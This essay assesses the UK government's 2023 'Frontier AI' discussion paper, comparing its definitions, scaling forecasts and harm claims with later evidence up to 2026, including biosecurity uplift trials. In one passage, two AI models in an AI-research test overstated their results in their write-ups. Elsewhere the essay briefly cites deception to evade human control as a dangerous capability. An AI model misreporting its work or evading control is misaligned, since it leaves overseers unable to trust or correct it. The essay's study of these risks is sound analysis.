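# The UK government's 2023 discussion paper "Frontier AI: capabilities and risks" and its claims

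## The paper and its definition of frontier AI

The UK government's *Frontier AI* (2023) is a discussion paper on what the most advanced AI models can do, how they may improve and what harm they may cause. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published it on 25 October 2023 to inform the AI Safety Summit, which the UK hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, presented it in a speech on 26 October. According to Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit*, he described the loss of human control over AI as among "the most unlikely but extreme cases" and told the public not to lose sleep over it.

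The paper is not a statement of government policy. In the acknowledgements, the UK government thanked eight outside reviewers: Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner; Sara Hooker of Cohere For AI; Arvind Narayanan of Princeton; William Isaac of Google DeepMind; Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center; Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face; Alexander Babuta of the Alan Turing Institute; and John McDermid of the University of York. They "only provided comments for consideration", and the text does not represent their views. Some of them disagree strongly about whether AI could cause a catastrophe.

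The paper's 279 footnotes cite journal articles, preprints, company announcements, newspaper stories and a few reports that were still unpublished in October 2023, though some only define a term. A footnote after a claim is therefore a poor guide to the strength of the evidence for it.

The main paper has three annexes, and people have confused them with it from the start. Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to PM speech on AI*, a collection of scientists' comments, credits the main paper to the Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises ministers. GO-Science in fact wrote the first annex, the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, after consulting more than 50 experts between April and September 2023. The second is the UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*. It leaves out military risks, and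 its sources include intelligence assessments that outsiders cannot check. The third, GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* (2024), describes five ways AI might develop by 2030. DSIT added it as Annex C on 28 April 2025. The main paper has the same update date, but the publication record lists no other change.

### How developers build the models, and how the argument runs

Most frontier models are large language models (LLMs), such as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Developers build them in two phases. In pre-training, a model processes an enormous amount of text, repeatedly predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word. Its first predictions are random. After each prediction, the training program adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the right token slightly more probable next time. By the end, the model predicts the next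 word of an arbitrary document better than people do. It also learns a good deal of grammar, facts and programming, because these help with prediction. In the second phase, fine-tuning, developers train the model further on a small, carefully chosen dataset so that it does particular tasks well and behaves as they and its users expect.

Pre-training takes the vast majority of the computing power that goes into a model. In 2023 the UK government put the full cost of developing a leading model at tens of millions of pounds and expected it to reach hundreds of millions or even billions. Improvements after pre-training are far cheaper. A developer can write better prompts, connect the model to a web browser, or add a scaffold, which is software that prompts the model to plan a task and carry it out step by step. A model with a scaffold is an AI agent. The best-known agent in late 2023, AutoGPT,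 often got stuck in loops. The low cost of these improvements matters to the paper's case because it lets many people make a frontier model more capable once they have access to it, even though only a few companies can build one.

From this starting point DSIT's argument goes in steps. Current models already do a wide range of useful work, though unreliably. They will probably go on improving for several years, because performance rises predictably with compute and data, although nobody can foretell which particular skills will appear. Next come six "cross-cutting risk factors", conditions that make several dangers worse at once:

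- Developers do not know how to design safe models for open-ended uses such as free conversation.
- Nobody has a dependable way to test whether a model is safe.
- Tracking who uses a model, and for what, may be difficult.
- The industry has no established safety standards.
- Companies have too little incentive to pay for safety, since society as a whole bears much of the harm.
- A few firms may come to dominate the market.

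DSIT then discusses the harms themselves under three headings. Societal harms include a degraded information environment, disruption of the labour market and bias. Misuse covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation. The third heading, loss of control, is the most disputed.

The paper's conclusion is modest compared with the dangers it lists. DSIT finds "that doing further research is necessary", and the PDF edition, the UK government's *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023), includes the need for research in its subtitle. DSIT puts this more strongly near the end: "Regardless of likelihood, these risks require further research". This is hard to disagree with, partly because it takes so little evidence to support. Readers can accept it whether they expect a catastrophe or think one very unlikely, but they don't learn from it which risk to study first.

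DSIT said the "overarching risk" was "a loss of trust in and trustworthiness of this technology", which would permanently deny people its benefits. No footnote supports this and no chapter develops it. It is best read as a statement of purpose. The government wanted the benefits of AI and presented work on safety as the way to get them.

### A definition that moves

The UK government defined "frontier AI" as "highly capable general-purpose AI models" that can do many kinds of task and "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". In October 2023 these were mainly the LLMs behind ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Bard, though DSIT acknowledged that frontier systems might be built on other technology, then or later.

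DSIT's definition sets no threshold for model size, test scores or compute, and doesn't say how close a model must come to the best one to "match" it. What counts as frontier AI depends on what other models exist. GO-Science noted in its scenarios report that GPT-4 arguably met four definitions: it was an LLM, a generative AI system (one that creates new content), a foundation model (one that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks) and frontier AI. In December 2026 GPT-4 still meets the first three, but it is no longer frontier AI because later models have overtaken it.

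That assumes "today" means the day someone applies the definition. If it means October 2023, GPT-4 will always count as frontier AI, as will most of the capable general models released since. GO-Science evidently intended the first reading, because in its scenarios frontier AI means the most capable and general models available in 2030.

In Annex A, GO-Science wrote that future systems would need better memory, planning and accuracy, among other things, to "fully meet the definition of Frontier AI". This is odd because the definition required a model to match the most advanced models of 2023, which those models did by definition. The sentence makes sense only if "highly capable" or "general-purpose" sets a fixed standard that GPT-4 had not reached, and nobody wrote down what that standard was. In *AI Safety Summit*, its introduction to the summit, the UK government acknowledged that the work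 of locating the frontier was still under way.

This looseness does little harm in a discussion paper, and it keeps attention on the newest models, which people know least about. But a dangerous model leaves the category as soon as enough more capable ones appear. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends "frontier AI" for the most advanced models at a given time but adds that policy should not be limited to them.

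Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) had already defined the term differently in *Frontier AI Regulation*, reserving it for highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety. Their examples include helping a non-expert make a biological weapon and evading human control by deception. This definition depends on danger, so a model does not leave the category merely because a competitor improves. DSIT counted GPT-4 as frontier AI, whereas Anderljung and colleagues judged that deployed models did not yet appear to have dangerous capabilities of this kind, but that the next generation might.

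A regulator has to know which models to examine before anyone has established that they are dangerous, so the test has to be whether a model could be dangerous, and applying that test requires a proxy. Anderljung and colleagues suggested starting with models that advance the state of the art, and identifying those by the amount of compute used to train them. This brings their definition close to DSIT's. They also conceded that their definition was too imprecise to use in regulation.

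Lawmakers mostly wrote the proxy into their rules. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed two days before the summit, required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* pointed out that the threshold was lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data; the order set it at 10²³. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed later that year, also use 10²⁶. OpenAI never published a figure for GPT-4, but outside estimates of about 2 × 10²⁵ would put it above the European threshold and below the American threshold of 10²⁶.

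A big advantage of a compute threshold is that developers can tell in advance whether the law applies to them. But it measures what goes into a model, not what the model can do, and the relation between the two changes. DSIT cited research in which better algorithms roughly halved the compute needed for a given result each year. At that rate, a capability that took 10²⁶ operations in October 2023 would take an eighth of that three years later, well below the American threshold. DSIT's wording, unlike a fixed number, stays current as models improve, but it leaves room for disagreement about where the frontier lies.

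### Narrow AI and the dispute over scope

A second difficulty concerns narrow AI, which does one task or a small set of tasks. A diagram in the paper's introduction shows that the summit covered both frontier AI and narrow AI with dangerous capabilities, such as models for bioengineering. Directly below the diagram, the government said the paper would not cover powerful narrow systems, and gave as examples AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, and the image generator DALL·E 3. But the pages on biology discuss AlphaFold2 and other design tools, on the grounds that a general model can operate them and make them accessible to more people.

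The paper does not keep to this exclusion elsewhere either. DSIT's examples of misaligned systems already in use are recommendation algorithms and medical software, neither of which is frontier AI. The misuse chapter opens with the forecast that frontier AI "will almost certainly continue to lower the barriers to entry" for unsophisticated attackers. This forecast comes almost word for word from Annex B, where it is about generative AI, a wider category that includes the kind of image generators DSIT had ruled out.

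Several experts objected to the scope on the day of the speech. Kieran Zucker, a health data scientist at the University of Leeds, told the Science Media Centre that task-specific AI is much more common than frontier AI and that most of the risks apply equally to it. Nicole Wheeler of the University of Birmingham, who had worked on a report about AI and biological attacks that DSIT used, was pleased with the government's framing but thought that models built for specific tasks in biology posed more of a risk at the time than frontier models. She expected this to change. Her comment is more damaging than Zucker's because it concerns one of the gravest dangers in the paper and comes from someone sympathetic to the paper.

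Ben Brooks, head of policy at Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, criticised talk of "frontier risks" at a Royal Society event on 25 October, which Computer Weekly covered. He argued that it makes old questions of transparency, reliability and accountability look new, and narrows attention to "a small basket of speculative risks". He was speaking about the general mood before the summit, and his criticism does not apply well to the paper, because the risk he thought most neglected, a collapse of competition, is one of DSIT's six risk factors. Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute was relieved to find more in the government's reports about known, near-term harms than he had expected, but he called the lack of attention to environmental impact a huge oversight.

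Others rejected the word "frontier" itself. Helfrich (2024), in *The harms of terminology*, called for people to stop using it. Schneier on Security's *How the "Frontier" Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (2024) traced the problem to American history, in which people used the idea of a frontier open for the taking to justify conquest and exploitation. This may be a good reason to choose another word, but it doesn't affect whether DSIT's claims about the models are true.

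The government defended the summit's narrow scope by arguing that a small set of harms was most likely to arise at the frontier, and that these needed an urgent international conversation that nobody was holding. Bias, misinformation and automation already had other forums, such as the OECD, the Council of Europe and the G7's Hiroshima process. The summit therefore concentrated on misuse and loss of control, while the paper kept societal harms as a full third category. Michael Frank, writing for CSIS, credited the government with a precise scope and noted that it had invited countries outside the G7, the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI, including China, Kenya and Indonesia. He also reported that many in civil society thought powerful companies had captured the subject of AI safety.

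The limited focus seems reasonable for a two-day meeting. Excluding narrow AI from the paper is harder to defend, since the government's own diagram included dangerous narrow AI among the summit's concerns. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by a largely Chinese group with a Cambridge researcher as co-lead, uses a broader definition. Like the UK paper, it defines frontier AI by capability, with a moving boundary and no compute threshold, but it includes models at the frontier of "general-purpose or specialized domains" and the agents and robots that people build on them.

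### What followed the summit

The governments at Bletchley Park agreed on the Bletchley Declaration. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, describe it as the first major international declaration on AI safety that both the United States and China signed. In his speech of 26 October, Sunak had announced an AI Safety Institute, which would test new models so that the state no longer had to rely on developers' own checks. It has been called the AI Security Institute since 2025. Sunak had declined to rush into regulation. The government elected in 2024 promised rules for the developers of the most advanced models, but Ritchie and colleagues found in 2025 that it had not yet delivered them.

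In the same speech, Sunak proposed a global panel of experts modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The *International AI safety report* came out of the summit. Bengio, one of DSIT's eight reviewers, led about 100 experts on the report, and its first full edition appeared in January 2025. The AI Security Institute published a second in 2026, with the support of more than 30 countries, according to Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks*. Both editions cover "general-purpose AI", the term the EU AI Act also uses, so their findings do not depend on which models are the best at the time.

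## Claims based on measured trends: current capabilities and scaling

DSIT's argument begins with what models can do and why they will improve. These claims have the best evidence in the paper. Much of that evidence is numerical, so readers can check the calculations. They can also compare the forecast DSIT based on it with three years of further progress.

### What models could and could not do in 2023

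"Frontier AI: capabilities and risks" listed a dozen things that frontier models could do "with varying degrees of success and reliability". These included holding a long conversation, writing working code from a plain request, scoring highly in school and undergraduate exams, translating, summarising long documents, explaining why a new joke was funny and solving problems from high-school mathematics competitions. The paper illustrated the pace of change with a puzzle about how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. GPT-2's answer in 2019 was irrelevant. A year later, GPT-3 suggested putting the eggs on the book and the bottle on the eggs. GPT-4 began by arranging the eggs on the book in a three-by-three square. One puzzle is weak evidence, but exam results also improved. On calculus questions, GPT-3.5 scored below most people, while GPT-4, released months later, scored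 around the human median.

"Frontier AI: capabilities and risks" also lists specific weaknesses. Models regularly made false statements confidently, which led Meta to withdraw Galactica, a model for scientists, after three days. They also lost track of what they were doing on long tasks. The testing group ARC Evals tried four agents, which were inconsistent even at listing the top ten BBC news stories and failed to identify a company's newest employees. Models also had no information about the particular company or codebase they were supposed to work on. Researchers disagreed about whether the models reasoned at all, since rewording a question so that it no longer resembled the training text lowered their scores.

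DSIT also claimed that frontier AI might be more capable than tests indicate, because people often discover surprising abilities after a model's release. The only source cited for that sentence, in footnote 48, is *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Evans and colleagues, 2023), which describes a surprising failure. A model that has learned "A is B" often cannot work out that B is A. For example, GPT-4 could usually name Tom Cruise's mother, but usually failed to name her son when given her name. Footnote 60 correctly cites the same paper as evidence of a limitation.

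Other evidence supports the claim better. Telling a model to think step by step raised its scores in maths and logic without any change to the model, so tests with plainer prompts had understated its ability. The AI Security Institute (AISI) later found a similar effect with scaffolds. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best scaffolds raised success rates on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, by almost 40% in late 2024. But tests can also overstate a model's ability, which DSIT did not consider here. In March 2026 METR (formerly ARC Evals) reported in its *Notes* that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written code changes that pass SWE-bench's automatic tests.

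### The trend figures

DSIT attributed progress to more compute, more data and better algorithms. Its figures are easier to compare as yearly rates:

| Quantity | DSIT's figure | Change in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used in training | up 55 million times in a decade | × 5.9 |
| Spending on compute | up 200% a year | × 3 |
| Cost of a given amount of compute | down 30% a year | × 0.7 |
| Compute needed for a given result | halves each year | × 0.5 |
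| Training data | up over 50% a year | × 1.5 or more |

The first three rows are inconsistent. If each year spending triples and compute gets 30% cheaper, developers can buy 3 ÷ 0.7, or about 4.3, times as much compute as the year before. Over ten years, that is an increase of about 2 million times, not 55 million. Sevilla and colleagues (2022), whom DSIT cites in both places, found that training compute doubled about every six months. That is a fourfold increase each year, which agrees with the lower rate. The 55 million figure probably comes from comparing a small system that one researcher trained for a few pounds with the largest system of 2023, so extrapolating from it would greatly overestimate growth.

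Footnote 89 contains an arithmetic slip. DSIT took a reported $50 million for the compute to train GPT-4, assumed it would triple every year for seven years, and arrived at $150 billion for a single training run. But 3⁷ is 2,187, so the answer is about $109 billion. The main text gives the figure as "hundreds of billions of pounds", although even $150 billion was only a little over £120 billion at the time. Footnote 18 gives a different cost for GPT-4, more than $100 million, citing OpenAI's chief executive. The two GPT-4 figures could both be right if the higher one covers more than the compute for the final run. The slip hardly affects the argument, because spending that triples every year would grow from $109 billion to $150 billion in less than four months.

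For language models, DSIT based its claim about algorithms on an analysis that was still unpublished, but a later study found a similar rate of improvement. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of published model recipes and public datasets, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. Better data cut the compute needed for a given result 12-fold, and better model design cut it 3.7-fold. Together, these give a 44-fold saving in six years, or about 1.9-fold a year, which is very close to DSIT's claim that the compute needed halves annually. Most of the saving came from better data, but DSIT had credited algorithms. The training runs used at most 10¹⁹ operations, about a two-millionth of the outside estimate of GPT-4's training compute, so the split may be different at the frontier.

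### Scaling laws and sudden skills

Developers were willing to spend so much because they could predict part of what they would get, namely the model's loss, which measures its error at next-word prediction. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate" as the next word. The negative natural logarithm of that probability measures the error on that word. The loss is the average of this error over many tokens, and lower is better.

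Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to the results:

L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

Here N is the number of weights in the model and D is the number of tokens in its training data. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms are the loss added by having a finite model and finite data. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E at 1.69, A at 406.4, B at 410.7, α at 0.34 and β at 0.28. For their own model Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94 when the terms are added before rounding. Ten times the weights and ten times the text, which takes about 100 times the compute, would lower the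 loss to 1.81. The returns diminish steeply, but developers can calculate them before they spend the money.

The work also showed that developers get the best results by increasing model size and data in equal proportion. If compute grows 4.3 times a year, data should therefore roughly double each year, faster than the 50% growth in DSIT's figures. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) cites an estimate of 300 trillion tokens for the world's stock of text, while leading models were using about 15 trillion. That stock would last about seven years if data use grew 50% a year, and a little over four if it doubled every year. Either way, DSIT's expectation that developers would need new sources of data after 2030 looks sensible.

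The formula does not predict which tasks a model with a loss of 1.81 can do. The loss is an average over all kinds of text. Long multiplication makes up a tiny share of that text, so a model could get much better at it with hardly any effect on the average. This is why DSIT was willing to forecast average scores but not specific skills.

The discussion paper cited Wei and colleagues (2022) for sudden gains. They collected tasks, such as three-digit addition, on which small models scored near zero or no better than chance and models above a certain size did well. Schaeffer and colleagues (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that most of the suddenness comes from the scoring. If an answer is ten tokens long and the test gives credit only when all ten are right, a model that gets each token right 50% of the time will pass about 0.1% of the questions.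 At 80% per token it will pass 11%, and at 95%, 60%. The test score rises sharply even though accuracy per token rises steadily. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit instead, the jumps largely became smooth curves.

This makes the jump much less mysterious, but DSIT's practical point still holds. A program that is nearly right may still not run, so users experience the jump whatever its cause. To predict when it will come, a developer would have to know in advance how accuracy on that particular task will rise. In November 2026 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of the dangers of AI, looked at OpenAI's loss figures and remarked that nobody had predicted which skills would appear at which level (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

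Harish Tayyar Madabushi of the University of Bath raised a more basic objection in his comment for the Science Media Centre, attributing the supposedly emergent abilities to in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from a few examples. He argued that this, together with memory and a command of language, explained everything the models of the time could do, without any emergent reasoning. He thought larger models were unlikely to acquire such reasoning, and concluded that people could deploy LLMs without concern about hidden dangerous abilities. DSIT cited his research only as evidence that models rely on crude rules of thumb.

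Tayyar Madabushi's account of the 2023 models is a serious alternative to Wei's. But his conclusion about safety doesn't follow, because a model that can pick up a harmful task from a few examples can do that task, whatever the ability is called. No one has cleanly tested his prediction about size, because developers have changed how they train models as well as making them larger.

### Whether progress continued

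DSIT wrote in the body of the paper that rapid progress "will likely continue". It reasoned that progress came from several inputs at once, so a limit on one of them was unlikely to stop it. In the conclusion, DSIT dropped the "likely" and wrote that "Systematic trends driving recent growth will continue for the next several years", though nothing between the two passages justifies the change.

The paper's claims about scaling were tested within about a year. Caputo described reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were disappointed with their latest large pre-training runs, and noted that some leading researchers blamed a shortage of good data while others didn't think there was a problem. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, seemed to confirm the reports. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* says many people found the model disappointing.

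But developers had already turned to reasoning models, which they train with reinforcement learning. This rewards a model for reaching correct answers, so it learns to work through a problem at length before replying. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models with roughly the same pre-training loss. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127, and the reasoning model o3 had 149. DSIT's reasoning therefore held up well, although the new approach arrived years before 2030. However, DSIT also described improvements after pre-training as cheap enough for a wide range of people to make, which is not true of reinforcement learning on this scale.

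Progress in pre-training then sped up again. In November 2026 *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, gave the loss of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists the values, which run from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4 to below 0.8. At a loss of 0.99, a model typically gives the right token a probability of about 37%. At 0.76, the level at which OpenAI's models began to produce major mathematical results, the probability is about 47%. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data, leaving out OpenAI's internal model. On these lines, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

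People disagree about how much the bend means. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years and then applied two years of ordinary research all at once. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI concedes that its sample of code is small. gw's explanation seems the simplest. If it is correct, the steep line after February 2026 is partly catching up and will not last. It would also mean that the pessimists of 2025 were right that OpenAI was having difficulties, but wrong that progress had reached a limit.

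The loss doesn't capture what reinforcement learning adds, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, led the 2020 work on scaling laws that DSIT cites. Ivanov estimated the size of this omission in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. Among reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, those with the same loss still improved about half as fast as the best such models overall, with a range of 35% to 75%. He is unsure whether this holds for the leading companies' models.

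Broader measures show progress speeding up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four metrics and attributed it to reasoning models. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, Epoch AI put the best score at 147 in April 2025 and 159 in March 2026. In its newsletter of 11 November 2026, the group gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174, above the earlier trend. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, by a pseudonymous writer, suggests instead that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled once, in 2024, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025, perhaps because Anthropic took up large-scale reinforcement learning later. On that view, the pace need not keep rising.

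Compute has also kept growing, but more slowly. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of newly sold AI chips was growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023.

Models have improved unevenly on the weaknesses DSIT listed, and most on long tasks. AISI found that the best models of late 2023 completed fewer than 5% of software tasks that take a person at least an hour, and that by mid-2025 they completed over 40%. Since then, models have begun to become too capable for the tests to measure precisely. METR's estimate of the task length that Claude Opus 4.6 can handle ranges from 5 to 66 hours, and a METR researcher quoted in the newsletter Understanding AI calls the measurement "extremely noisy". Context windows have also grown. Anthropic advertised one of 100,000 tokens in 2023, and by 2026 Epoch AI was describing models that accept about a million.

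Agents still get stuck, but in stranger ways than before. Willison (2026) quotes Theo Browne's review of GPT-6.2 Astra, which he asked to build a new video game level. The model managed a team of subagents well for two hours, then stopped to ask him which of two obscurely named video files another agent should write.

The most striking change is in mathematics. DSIT's example in 2023 was high-school competition problems. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), by the LessWrong writer djbinder, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved between 1992 and 2025. A model cannot have memorised a proof that nobody had found, so these results are strong evidence that models do more than recite.

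### AI in AI research

In 2023, AI models already helped researchers write code, generate training data and adjust the design of other models. DSIT thought that further automation of AI development "may accelerate the pace of AI progress significantly", but the sources it cited for this prediction were arguments rather than measurements.

Measurements have since appeared, but they are hard to interpret. METR (2026) found that AI tools from early 2025 slowed experienced programmers down, while newer ones appear to speed them up. In July 2026 Thomas Kwa argued in METR's *Notes* that Anthropic's researchers probably work more than twice as fast with coding agents. He inferred this, under standard economic assumptions, from the company's report that its staff merge eight times as much code per day as before. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research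 and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised the work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's models.

Epoch AI set a harder test in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen, and let them run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. The test covered only one task, and newer models have already replaced both, but it suggests that in 2026 AI took over research labour faster than it became able to come up with research ideas.

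None of this establishes how much AI is now speeding up AI progress as a whole. The steep fall in OpenAI's loss would be expected if models were already improving their successors, but gw explains it without assuming that they are. Lorica reports that Pachocki thinks AI could contribute to a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027.

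## Claims based on experiments and reported cases: societal harms and misuse

A capable model does harm only when somebody uses it and the result is worse than it would have been without AI. DSIT had less evidence for its claims about such harm than for its claims about capabilities. It relied on a few experiments, many news reports and some cases that did not involve frontier AI. Its confidence did not always match the evidence. It was most confident about misuse, predicting that frontier AI would "almost certainly" keep lowering the barriers for less skilled attackers.

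### Societal harms

DSIT called the risk to the information environment "significant". It argued that AI can produce realistic false content cheaply, that chatbots also invent things by accident, and that the public is poorly prepared. For the last point, it cited a 2022 survey by Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, in which 30% of adults who go online were unsure whether information was true or didn't think about it. It also cited a few real cases. In one, Tesla's lawyers told a court that Elon Musk's recorded statements might be deepfakes, which shows that people can exploit the existence of AI fakes without making any. But for its claims that AI could incite violence and worsen public health crises, DSIT cited reporting on Facebook before the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021 and a 2020 article on misinformation about Covid-19. These sources show that false information can be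 dangerous, but not how much AI adds to the danger, because the events happened before ChatGPT existed.

DSIT was more cautious about jobs, calling the effects "uncertain and shapeable". It named IT, finance and law as the most exposed sectors, and put the disruption in perspective with a figure from the economist David Autor: "in 1940, 60% of job categories today didn't exist". This misstates Autor's estimate, which is that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. Because he counted workers rather than job categories, a few large new occupations could account for much of that share. His estimate still supports the broader point that new kinds of work emerge, but over 78 years, which offers little reassurance to someone looking for a first job now.

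The evidence that AI has affected employment is strongest for first jobs. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France reported in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but it detected no fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. AI has probably reduced hiring of beginners in some jobs, but the Canadian result suggests that something else has too. DSIT compared sectors and did not discuss age, so it did not identify young workers as the group that may be most affected.

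The chapter on bias explains that models learn from text that contains stereotypes and underrepresents many cultures, and that they pick up whatever associations help them predict the next word. Deleting race and gender from the data doesn't solve this, because a model can infer both from names and places. This suggests that models will disadvantage the groups that society already disadvantages, but recent tests don't always show this. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, had leading models screen job applicants. An instruction to avoid bias worked in simplified tests but failed once the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black over white applicants and women over men. This fits DSIT's warning that models can be biased,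 but nobody could have predicted the direction of the bias from the training text alone.

When the government renamed its AI testing institute in February 2025, it directed it towards crime and national security and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

In comments to the Science Media Centre in 2023, Kerry McInerney, an AI ethics researcher at Cambridge, warned against pushing bias and misinformation aside "as mere 'social harms'" and said that any discussion of AI safety had to deal with political and economic inequality. This criticism is only partly fair to the paper, which gives these harms a full category and describes discrimination by a model as "a kind of alignment problem". It applies more to the summit and the institute's later remit. Brent Mittelstadt's complaint that the paper omits environmental impacts is harder to answer. The paper describes the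 rapid growth of training compute but does not discuss the electricity this takes, and its main text mentions climate change only as an analogy for other problems.

### Biology and the comparison with web search

DSIT judged that the effect of 2023 models on biological and chemical security was "still limited" but expected it to grow, and noted that experts disagreed about how much. Six of the 16 footnotes in this part cite the same Nuclear Threat Initiative report, which was still unpublished. DSIT admitted that it was unclear whether frontier AI added anything to existing tools such as web search, because studies did not yet control for access to those tools. This admission is hard to reconcile with the phrase "almost certainly" at the start of the same chapter.

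One study DSIT cited, by Soice and colleagues (2023), had students without scientific training question chatbots for an hour about how somebody might cause a pandemic. The chatbots gave worrying answers, but no second group tried the same task with a search engine, so the students might have learned as much without AI. The study therefore could not measure what researchers call uplift, the difference in results between two such groups.

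Since 2024, developers and research groups have run trials with a comparison group. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) collects many of them (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). The early ones include trials by the research organisation RAND and by Anthropic, and OpenAI's tests of biologists and students. Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States later ran a small laboratory pilot. The largest studies are more recent. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices up to 13 hours to work on a problem on a computer. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, had novices work in a real laboratory for eight weeks.

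| Trial | Participants | Setting | Result with AI, against internet alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 15 teams | On paper | No significant difference |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 biologists, 50 students | On paper | Small gain, not significant |
| Anthropic, 2024 | 30 experts | On paper | No significant difference |
| Anthropic, 2025 (Claude Opus 4) | A small group | On paper | 2.5 times the score |
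| AISI, 2025 | Non-experts | On paper | 4.7 times the odds of a feasible protocol |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 57 novices | On a computer | 4.2 times as accurate |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 8 people | Laboratory | No evidence of uplift |
| Los Alamos, 2025 | 10 novices | Laboratory | Tendency in favour of AI, too few people to be sure |
| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | 153 novices | Laboratory | 5.2% finished, against 6.6% |

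Trials using written tasks found little effect in 2024 and large effects later, as expected if the models had improved. Nobody has yet shown a clear effect in the laboratory.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, warns against directly comparing uplift estimates from different kinds of study. AISI's figure, for instance, is a ratio of odds. If 20% of the internet group had written a feasible protocol, 4.7 times the odds would mean that 54% of the AI group had, which is 2.7 times the share. The size of a multiple also depends on the starting point. According to the blog post *Novice Uplift?*, the fourfold gain that Zhang and colleagues measured was a rise in accuracy from about 5% to 17%, so most answers were still wrong.

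Hong and colleagues ran the most realistic trial. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. Participants worked alone on tasks that together model the making of a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it. Without a comparison group, the study would have given the badly misleading impression that AI had enabled one novice in 20 to complete those tasks.

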